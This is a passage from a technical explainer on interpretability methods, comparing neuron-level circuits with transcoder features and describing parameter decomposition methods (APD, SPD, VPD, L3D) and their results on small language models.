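These experiments changed units that the original network itself computes, so they avoid the circularity of suppressing a transcoder's features. They are good evidence that a few groups of neurons carry the steps from city to state to capital, but weaker evidence that the diagram is complete. The original study gives no role to the other 234 neurons on the Dallas prompt and reports no faithfulness score for the 23 it picked.

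Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from all their traced circuits by hand. These neurons appeared in every dataset, at many token positions, and seemed to be always active. Leaving them out makes the graphs easier to read, and a constantly active neuron probably carries little information specific to Dallas. But the model may still need such a neuron to produce the right answer, and removing it from the graph hides any influence that passes through it.

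### Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

The verb-agreement experiment compared neurons with SAEs, but circuit tracing uses transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders. They made each MLP sparse by keeping only its most active neurons, and they counted each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

The reason for the split lies in how recent models compute a neuron. Each neuron reads its input $x$ along two directions, $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, and multiplies the results:

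$$a = \phi(g)\,u,\qquad g = W_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x,\qquad u = W_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x.$$

For large positive $g$, the nonlinear function $\phi(g)$ is close to $g$ itself, so $a\approx gu$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,W_{\mathrm{gate}} + g\,W_{\mathrm{up}}.$$

If $g=3$ and $u=3$, the activation is about 9 and the neuron is most sensitive to the direction $W_{\mathrm{up}}+W_{\mathrm{gate}}$. If $g=3$ and $u=-3$, the activation is about −9 and the neuron is most sensitive to $W_{\mathrm{up}}-W_{\mathrm{gate}}$. These two directions are nearly perpendicular in the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations therefore come from different kinds of input and push the residual stream in opposite directions, which explains some of what looks like polysemanticity.

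At each layer and token, the sparsified MLP keeps the 32, 64 or 128 most active units and sets the others to zero. The down-projection then produces an output as usual, and a trained linear map corrects it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski judged the sparse version of the MLPs on reconstruction and replacement. Reconstruction measures how closely each layer's output matches the original MLP's, as the fraction of variance left unexplained. Replacement uses KL divergence to measure how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's when the sparse MLPs run in place of the original ones. A sparse version can do badly on reconstruction but well on replacement, because an error in a direction that later layers don't use changes the MLP's output but not the model's predictions.

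Without the trained map, sparsified neurons did badly on both reconstruction and KL divergence. In Gemma 3 4B, they left more than 100% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average output. With the map, they had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in this and other models, but transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Adding a second trained map, from the layer's input, improved the neurons' reconstruction but not their KL divergence.

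Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn makes no difference to the model's behaviour. That seems plausible, but the comparison wasn't quite even. They trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better, and they describe no such tuning for the transcoders. A fairer test would give the transcoders a similar map.

More strikingly, they found that many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

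They examined 13 published transcoders, including two CLTs, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives some of the results for a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Share of the transcoder's features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
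| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but they are active so often that they make up a large share of active features. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. In early layers, they made up at most a third of the nodes. The results also depend on the threshold. At 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of active features, and more than half for only seven of the 13 transcoders.

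These features can also matter a lot for behaviour. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and ablating their contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

If a feature reflects something real in the network, it should reappear when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Widening the transcoder about 30 times, to a million features, only roughly doubled the number that reappeared, to 22,000, and just under half of those were neuron features.

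However, that experiment used TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active. The result was very different for a JumpReLU transcoder, in which each feature has its own threshold. About 67,000 of its 262,000 features reappeared in a second run, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. At least four fifths of the stable features were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are. This is the biggest gap in the case against transcoders, because if the network represented some concepts with combinations of neurons, we would expect to find stable features that match no single neuron.

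### Where transcoders still do better

Transcoder features are much better than single neurons at picking out rare, specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and found the single neuron and the single transcoder feature that best detected each one. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated each unit contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. A classifier using eight neurons did almost as well as one using eight features, so the neurons do contain the information, but no single neuron is dedicated to it.

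The size of this advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with a special method matched 21.7% of the phrases, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6%, and neurons matched 0.6%. Having more neurons may also help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has far more neurons than an ordinary model because it sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, and its neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

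Neurons did better on broader concepts. In all eight models tested, the best single neuron detected the concept at least as well, on average, as the best single transcoder feature across 113 classification tasks, on concepts such as sentiment, code and toxic language. But as the word pairs show, a unit can detect a concept in a test without responding mainly to it.

Transcoder features are also easier than neurons to interpret across their full range of activity. In another test, a language model was given ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to identify which unit a further excerpt activated. It did about equally well with neurons and transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be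 wrong about its weaker ones, which are more common.

In attribution graphs, the published Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than sparsified neurons at the usual graph sizes of 10 to 100 active units per token, though TopK transcoders did not. A graph that includes every neuron gets a perfect score but is no longer sparse.

### One neuron, several jobs

A small circuit can be made of neurons with several meanings, as long as each neuron does something consistent on the task at hand.

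Arora and colleagues, for example, traced circuits for 10,000 sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For each digit, they scored neurons by how often they contributed more to a sum ending in that digit than to a sum ending in another. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Every digit had at least one neuron that scored well, and a neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999. As a check, they also looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which shouldn't matter for addition in base ten. Those scores were close to chance.

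The automatic description of the neuron for sums ending in 1 is about the word "and" before lists. Either the description is poor or the neuron does something else in ordinary text, and we can't determine which from the circuit. Some neurons also have more than one role within the task. One in layer 20 scored above 0.9 both for sums ending in 6 and for sums ending in 7.

Concepts can also be spread over several neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", they found no neuron for "red" in layer 22, but three neurons with several meanings each were active together. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a unit that responded specifically to red. This is a small case study, but researchers invented learned dictionaries for this kind of situation. Similarly, when Arora and colleagues had a model name the opposite of a word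 in one of nine languages, they found hundreds of neurons that tracked the language of the prompt but no single neuron for the idea of an opposite.

A label such as "say a capital" is therefore safest when it describes only what a neuron does on a particular set of prompts. That is enough to explain an answer about Dallas, but not to predict what the neuron will do in unrelated text.

### What frozen attention leaves out

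Arora and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed when they trace edges between neurons, so their graphs, like attribution graphs, don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. For example, an edge from a "Dallas" neuron to a "Texas" neuron at a later token doesn't show why a head attended to "Dallas".

This affects most of the network. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their strongest activations back to the tokens responsible. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers increasingly depended on more distant text, which can reach them only through attention. Path patching can test which components determine the tokens a head attends to, as Wang and colleagues did for name mover heads, but Arora and colleagues have not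 yet traced how MLP neurons affect attention patterns.

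## How does parameter decomposition split a network's weights?

A circuit of neurons can only use the units the architecture provides. If a network represents "red" across three neurons that also have other functions, the circuit has to list all three. Parameter decomposition, like a transcoder, looks for better units, but in the network's own weights. It writes the weights as a sum of parts and tries to find parts such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

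Parameter decomposition can work because a network doesn't use all of its weights on every input. If the input to a matrix is (1, 0), the matrix's second column is multiplied by 0, so changing that column doesn't affect the output. But columns are an arbitrary way to divide the weights. Parameter decomposition aims to divide them into parts that each carry out one step of the network's computation, whichever neurons, heads or layers that step involves.

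### Four conditions

There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum of other matrices, so the method needs some conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues set four:

1. The parts add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few parts as possible on any given input.
3. The output stays the same if we remove any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

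Without the simplicity condition, the whole network could count as one part. Without the condition that each input needs few parts, every weight could be a separate part. And if the parts didn't have to add up to the network's weights, they might have nothing in common with the network except its output, which is the problem with transcoders.

Papers on parameter decomposition call the first condition "faithfulness" or "parameter faithfulness". It concerns the network's weights, unlike circuit faithfulness, which concerns its behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues use the third condition to put mechanistic faithfulness into practice.

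### Why "any combination" matters

Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. It splits naturally into two parts that each copy one coordinate:

$$W = e_1e_1^{\top} + e_2e_2^{\top},\qquad e_1=(1,0),\quad e_2=(0,1).$$

Now suppose the input $d=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ is common. Copying it requires both axis parts. We could add a spurious part $dd^{\top}$, which returns $d$ when its input is $d$, and mark it as the only part needed on $d$. This looks like an improvement, since $d$ now needs one part instead of two. To make the parts sum to the identity again, we also add $-dd^{\top}$ and mark it as never needed.

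| Parts left on | Output for the input $d$ |
|---|---|
| $dd^{\top}$ alone | $d$ |
| All four parts | $d$ |
| $dd^{\top}$ and the two axis parts | $2d$ |
| $dd^{\top}$ and $-dd^{\top}$ | 0 |

The network gives the right answer when all the unneeded parts are removed together and when every part is kept. Only removing some unneeded parts while keeping others shows that $dd^{\top}$ is not a separate piece of the computation. This test would detect the spurious part, which is similar to the feature in Olah's toy transcoder that memorised one repeated input.

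Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version. Each text in the training data gets its own part, which produces the right output on that text and is marked as unneeded on all the others. One more part, never needed, makes all the parts sum to the network's weights. This decomposition reproduces the network perfectly on the training data, but it is only a lookup table, and one could build it without examining the network's internals. It fails if parts belonging to other texts stay on.

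The condition also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and a second set explains the output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Otherwise, researchers could not build an explanation of the network from explanations of single prompts.

The condition counts two parts that cancel each other as needed if removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either one alone changes it. It is more lenient about redundant parts. In the earlier example of $\min(a+b,1)$ with $a=b=1$, we could mark $a$ as needed and $b$ as unneeded. This marking passes because the output is 1 whether $b$ is on or off, even though $b$ is one of the mechanism's two working parts.

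### APD: parts that span the whole network

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components. Each component is as long as the full list, so it can span several layers.

In each training step, APD first runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then adds up only the $k$ components with the highest estimates, runs the network with the sum as its weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original network's. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also matched some of the hidden activations, because the components could otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

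APD uses two further losses. One is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's weights. The other encourages simple components by penalising a smooth substitute for rank, the number of pieces $uv^{\top}$ needed to build a matrix. Rank itself is awkward to train on because it changes only in whole steps. APD has no version of the "any combination" condition.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks in which they had a good idea of the right answer. The simplest squeezes five input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

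$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Each of the five columns of $W$ represents one feature as a direction. When only the third feature is active, the network uses only the third column, so the right components are five matrices with one nonzero column each. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two pieces here, but APD found all five. Its columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11% too short.

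A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, which learned to approximate $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each input. The network had to share neurons between inputs, but APD still found a component for each input. Braun and colleagues tested these components by removing half of them at random. The error stayed small when the remaining half included the components for the active inputs and rose sharply when it didn't. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

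Memory was the main obstacle to using APD on larger networks. Each component is as large as the network, so in the worst case the memory needed grows with the square of the network's size. APD was also very sensitive to its settings, especially $k$, because choosing $k$ requires knowing in advance how many components an input should need. Finally, APD used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates can be badly wrong, as they can in attribution patching.

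### SPD: rank-one pieces and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) dealt with the memory problem by splitting each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_cV_c^{\top}.$$

A subcomponent takes the dot product of its input with $V_c$ and outputs $U_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For a 768×768 matrix, each subcomponent has 1,536 numbers, while the full matrix has 589,824.

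The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed has about 28 million weights in the matrices they split into 38,912 subcomponents. Storing these subcomponents takes about 121 million numbers, while storing the same number of APD components would have taken over a trillion.

SPD also replaced gradient estimates with a direct test of what the network can do without. Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each input. If it is 1, the subcomponent must stay on. If it is 0, we should be able to remove any amount of it. The test multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

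$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 can have any mask from 0.3 to 1. The network's output must stay about the same for every possible choice of the numbers $r_c$. Trying every choice is impossible, so SPD draws the numbers at random and trains the subcomponents to reproduce the output. One random draw per training step was enough.

SPD penalizes the total importance of the subcomponents, because otherwise it could mark every one as fully needed and pass every test. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own account of the method, compares it to Jenga, in which players remove as many blocks as they can while the tower stays up.

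SPD recovered the directions of the first toy network's five columns, and their lengths to within 1%. It also worked on a three-layer version of the shared-neuron network, while APD had not worked well on networks with more than two layers.

The most informative test added an identity matrix between the two halves of the five-feature network. A transcoder for that matrix could keep adding features, one for every input direction in the data, and each new feature would make its explanation sparser. The number of subcomponents can't grow this way because they must sum to the original matrix. SPD found two subcomponents, the smallest possible number, while APD failed on this network.

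The two methods also gave different results for the shared-neuron network. For the matrix that writes the neurons' results, APD found 100 components, roughly one per input, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always needed together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a badly chosen $k$. But SPD could split the matrix in much the same way when its importance penalty was too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting disappeared once they stopped masks from going slightly below zero, which the original training procedure had allowed.

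A mechanism can span several subcomponents, or several matrices, so its parts still have to be grouped. In the toy networks, it was obvious which subcomponents belonged together. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues added a procedure that clusters subcomponents often needed at the same token, but they rarely used it because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

### VPD: searching for the worst masks

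Random masks work well in toy networks but can miss serious errors in larger ones. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift some output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. The shifts cancel when all the subcomponents are on, and with random masks the total shift is typically about 0.03. But leaving on only the 50 that push upwards shifts the output by 0.5, and random masks will almost never produce that combination.

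Bushnaq and colleagues saw this happen when they trained without searching for bad masks. They could afterwards find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains against adversarial ablation. An optimiser adjusts the masks to damage the output as much as the importance values allow, while training adjusts the subcomponents to limit the damage.

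VPD also makes the sum exact by adding a remainder $\Delta$, the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which adapts VPD to selected data, writes out the masked matrix in full:

$$W'(m) = \sum_{c} m_c\,U_cV_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta = W-\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}.$$

The remainder resembles the error terms in an attribution graph, but error terms always stay on, so they can perform computation that the graph doesn't explain. VPD instead fixes the remainder's importance at 0, so the network has to work without it. In the identity example, $-dd^{\top}$ acts as the remainder, and switching it off exposes the spurious part.

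The full training loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal L = 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{random}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{imp}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{freq}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal L_{\Delta}.$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's, using the most damaging masks the optimiser has found. Searching from scratch at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD carries the masks over from one step to the next and improves them three times per step as new texts come in.

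Carrying the masks over also makes it harder to tailor them to one text, which helps because a perfect search would be too strict. The 100 small shifts might be harmless noise from circuits the network isn't using, as theories of superposition predict, and masks chosen for one particular text can always make such noise add up. Bushnaq and colleagues want to find masks that do damage on many texts, so they evaluate finished decompositions with new masks shared by every text in a batch.

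$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{random}}$ is the same divergence with masks drawn at random. It keeps training from stalling early on and from concentrating on the worst cases so heavily that results on ordinary ones get worse. At each token, VPD masks a random number of weight matrices, so it tests them both singly and together.

The importance loss $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{imp}}$ sums $|g|^p$ over all subcomponents, where $g$ is a subcomponent's importance, and averages the total over tokens. The power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, because training with a low power from the start would be harder. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at $p=2$ and about 0.4 at $p=0.4$, so by the end of training the loss is close to the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance.

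**Frequency.** Having rank one doesn't guarantee that a subcomponent is simple. Two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction add up to a single rank-one matrix:

$$uv_1^{\top}+uv_2^{\top} = u(v_1+v_2)^{\top}.$$

If two subcomponents are never needed at the same token, merging them doesn't increase the importance loss. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when its input pointed along $V_c$ and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar double role in neurons.

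$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{freq}}$ discourages merging by making frequent use more expensive. If $s_c$ is the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all the tokens in a batch, the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

A subcomponent that is fully needed at 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to the loss. Two subcomponents that are each needed at 500 tokens add about 8,970 together, so splitting the merged subcomponent reduces its contribution by about a tenth. Bushnaq and colleagues give an argument from information theory for this formula, but they chose it mainly because it worked. They say the field has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

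**Remainder.** $\mathcal L_{\Delta}$ is the average squared size of the remainder's entries. These entries are tiny, so the term has a large coefficient. At the end of training on the language model, it made up about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6, but that doesn't mean the remainder was important to the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend repeatedly multiplying the coefficient by ten until the subcomponents reproduce the model without the remainder, and they found that overshooting does little harm.

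Most of the tuning effort for VPD went into the importance coefficient and two learning rates, one for the subcomponents and one for the masks. VPD therefore still depends on human choices, but nobody has to guess how many parts each input needs.

### What stays in the original network and what doesn't

A masked model keeps the original architecture, whereas a transcoder can compute things that the original MLP could not. Parameter decomposition can still produce the wrong parts, but every combination of them is a possible setting of the network's weights. The masks differ from token to token, however, so a single pass over a text uses many versions of each matrix.

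The importance values come from outside the network being decomposed. In SPD, each subcomponent had its own tiny network that predicted its importance from a single number, how far the input pointed along $V_c$. This isn't enough for language, where importance also depends on the other tokens. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of a text containing the word "bank" twice. The tiny networks would give a subcomponent the same importance at both occurrences, even though the later one probably matters more for predicting the next word. The paper's solution was to add a small attention layer that shares information between tokens.

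Bushnaq and colleagues trained a separate eight-layer transformer to predict all the importance values at once. Its input is the original model's activations at every layer and token. When it predicts importance values for one token, it can also use activations from later tokens, which is useful because a subcomponent may be needed at that token only for a later prediction. Based on its published dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the 67-million-parameter model it helps to explain.

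If training used the importance values as masks, a transformer that large might learn to choose masks that produce the right output whatever the subcomponents were. Bushnaq and colleagues say that near-perfect scores would then be trivial to get. With random and adversarial masks, the transformer sets only the lower limit for each mask, and the model must still produce the right output when the masks take random or adversarial values above that limit. This makes it much harder for the transformer to make up for poor subcomponents, although how much harder depends on how thoroughly the search covers the possible masks.

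Even an accurate importance value shows only that a subcomponent is necessary, not why. It also doesn't measure how active the subcomponent is, since a subcomponent can respond strongly to its input and still have an importance of 0 if later layers suppress its output. It doesn't exactly measure the subcomponent's own causal effect either, because, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* notes, the effect of an ablation depends on interactions with the rest of the model.

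### Methods that drop the sum

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method called L3D, which splits gradients instead of weights. L3D measures the difference between the model's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that difference.

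A tiny model shows why this gradient is useful. Let $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let $y_r$ be the output on the other input. The gradient of $(y-y_r)^2$ with respect to the two weights is

$$2(y-y_r)\,(x_1,\,x_2).$$

The gradient points purely along $w_1$ if only $x_1$ is active, and along $w_2$ if only $x_2$ is active. From the gradients over many inputs, you can find two directions in weight space, one for each feature. In larger models, L3D learns a set of directions so that it can approximately rebuild any one gradient from a few of them.

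L3D's directions don't have to add up to the weights, and each is as likely to point backwards as forwards. They show where the model is sensitive, but not necessarily what can be removed. Like attribution patching, L3D misses weights whose effect has saturated, because their gradient is 0.

L3D still recovered the expected structure in four toy models, with reconstruction errors between 6% and 32% in the examples reported. Chrisman and colleagues also used it to learn 100 directions for one attention layer of a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Most of the directions seemed to have a recognisable role. For example, one mainly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and they present the result as preliminary.

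Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, keep rank-one parts but don't require them to sum to the matrix or pass ablation tests. They argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone aren't enough to determine which one the model uses. Their method ties each part to a feature of the model's activations and trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output. When they tested VPD's losses for the sum and for ablation, the effects on VPD itself were mixed, and adding the losses to a transcoder generally made it worse.

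They judged this by how readable the parts were and how precisely the parts could be used to edit the model. Neither measure tests whether the parts belong to the original computation, as the two conditions do. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder for a single matrix can be written as a set of rank-one parts that switch on and off. It then differs from a parameter decomposition mainly in what the parts are trained to do. Parts trained only to reproduce the matrix's output form a stand-in for the matrix, although Cao and colleagues do test theirs by subtracting them from the original weights.

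### Do a network's mechanisms add up?

A more basic objection is that the sum condition relies on weight linearity, the assumption that a network's mechanisms combine by adding their weights, which may not be true.

Take a matrix that multiplies everything by 5, in a network that represents three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_1=(1,0),\quad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.866),\quad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

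With three features in two dimensions, we can't give each feature a part that multiplies it by 5 and also have the parts add up to $M$. If each part is $5v_iv_i^{\top}$, the three parts add up to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5. If we shrink each part by a third, the sum is right, but each part multiplies its own feature by only 3.33, and the rest comes from the other two. A transcoder with tens of thousands of features has the same problem on a much larger scale.

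Mechanistic faithfulness rules out the three-way split, so this example doesn't count against parameter decomposition. If separate mechanisms handled the features, some setting of the weights would handle $v_2$ and $v_3$ correctly but not $v_1$. No such setting exists, because $v_1=-(v_2+v_3)$, so any matrix that multiplies $v_2$ and $v_3$ by 5 must also multiply $v_1$ by 5. $M$ is instead a single mechanism of rank two, which is how SPD treated the identity matrix in the five-feature network.

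The dispute is about what the sum requires beyond this. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that for every combination of them, some setting of the weights runs just that combination. Weight linearity adds that these settings are sums of fixed parts:

$$\theta_{ABC}=\theta_{AB}+\theta_C=\theta_A+\theta_B+\theta_C.$$

Removing C must then always mean subtracting the same numbers, with no adjustment to what remains.

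Nonlinear functions make this doubtful. Imagine a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $b$ is normally 1, so that the neuron returns $a$ whenever $a$ is positive. If we subtract the weight on $b$, we get $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, which is 0 for every $a$ up to 1. To handle $a$ correctly without $b$, we would also have to change the bias from −1 to 0.

However, some theoretical constructions show how a network could run many circuits on shared neurons, with the circuits' weights adding up to the network's weights apart from a little interference. Whether training produces such networks is unclear. The five-feature network provides little evidence, because each of its weights belongs to just one feature. The network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons is a harder case, but Braun and colleagues were unsure whether it really computes in superposition and deliberately used a different name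 for what it does.

If weight linearity fails in a real model, parameter decomposition will still return a result. In the ReLU example, it could mark the weight on $b$ as needed whenever $a$ matters, and the output would be correct. But the list of needed parts would be longer, and it would include some parts only because others can't work without them.

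## What has parameter decomposition found in language models?

Theory alone can't settle whether a real language model's weights are the sum of its mechanisms, so researchers have tried parameter decomposition on small models. In an early paper, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended SPD to transformers. They began with a model whose circuit they could predict.

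### From a toy circuit to two facts about sport

The model had two layers, with one attention head in each and no MLPs. Christensen and Riggs trained it on sequences of 64 tokens in which a special marker appeared twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model had to predict the token after the first marker. This takes the two steps of an induction head. The first layer flags the token that follows the marker, and the second layer finds that token and copies it.

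SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents per matrix. In five of the six query, key and value matrices, it used only one, which was active almost only at the tokens where the two-step circuit needs it. In the second layer's value matrix, it used 11, with about five active at once. That makes sense because this matrix has to pass on which of 128 possible tokens to predict, and a single rank-one subcomponent can only write multiples of one vector.

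The decomposed model reproduced the second layer's attention pattern almost exactly (a KL divergence of 0.002) but not the first layer's (0.385). One likely reason is that the training loss counted only the final prediction, which depends on the first layer's attention at a single token.

Christensen and Riggs then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two of them were active only at "obe" and "Bryant", and another only at "Woods". To test these, the researchers went back to the original matrix $W$ and removed whatever connected a subcomponent's read direction $\hat v$ to its write direction $\hat u$:

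$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat u^{\top} W \hat v)\,\hat u\hat v^{\top}.$$

This greatly lowered the probability of the correct sport and left unrelated facts largely intact. For Bryant, the full effect required suppressing a direction at both the first and the last name. The edit impaired recall of the sport from the athlete's name, but not of the athlete from the sport. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output "Tiger Woods".

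Processing two sentences uses very little of GPT-2, which leaves SPD a lot of spare capacity to learn mechanisms that GPT-2 doesn't have. For example, it could put a few new subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" and mark nearly everything else as unneeded. Christensen and Riggs often saw signs of this. They reduced it by replacing only a random subset of layers at each training step, so that a false mechanism couldn't depend on the other layers being replaced too. Because they tested the directions on the original weights, the result is decent evidence that GPT-2 uses those directions to recall these two facts, though it doesn't show what else the directions do.

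### A whole language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues went much further by using VPD on every layer of a language model at once. They trained the model themselves on the Pile, a large public collection of text. It has four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 matrices, which contain 28 million of the parameters, and left alone the table of token vectors, which contains the rest.

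VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents it was allowed. A subcomponent counted as used if its average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 had a causal importance above zero. That is eight or nine per matrix, whereas the matrices can have a rank of up to 768. The used subcomponents were unevenly distributed, with 3,709 in the first layer, 848 in the second, 1,943 in the third and 3,472 in the fourth.

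A small number of active parts is only useful if those parts do the model's work. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the masked model on new text, leaving out the remainder each time:

| What stays on | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks above each importance value | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
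| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means this probability is typically about a fifth lower.

"Pretraining compute recovered" translates a loss into a point in the original model's training. A figure of 11.8% means that the masked model predicts text as well as the original did when it had used 11.8% of its training compute. This sounds much worse than a one-fifth drop in the probabilities because loss falls quickly at the start of training and then very slowly, so most of the compute goes to the last small gains. The first 0.01 of extra loss lowers recovered compute by 18 percentage points, and the next 0.12 lowers it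 by another 55. At higher losses the training curve is steep, so going from 2.84 to 3.02 lowers it by only 19.

The 82.4% also measures something different from the figures below it. With every subcomponent on, it shows only how closely the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and they very nearly match. The masked rows show how well the model does without the parts marked as unneeded, and it can't quite do without them. Thousands of these parts are switched off at each token, and together they evidently contribute something. Random masks leave about half of each unneeded part in place, which would explain why they do better than removing the parts completely. But the subcomponents with importance between 0 and 0.1 hardly matter, since dropping them raises the loss by only 0.01.

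Bushnaq and colleagues found one other published figure to compare with VPD's. An SAE with 16 million features, replacing a single layer of GPT-4, recovered 10% of pretraining compute. VPD recovers 8% to 27% while masking every layer. But the measure depends on how efficiently each model's training used compute, so a comparison between GPT-4 and a 67-million-parameter model is weak evidence.

### Against transcoders trained on the same model

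Bushnaq and colleagues made a better comparison by using the same model for both methods. They trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on it, replaced all four MLPs at once, and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts.

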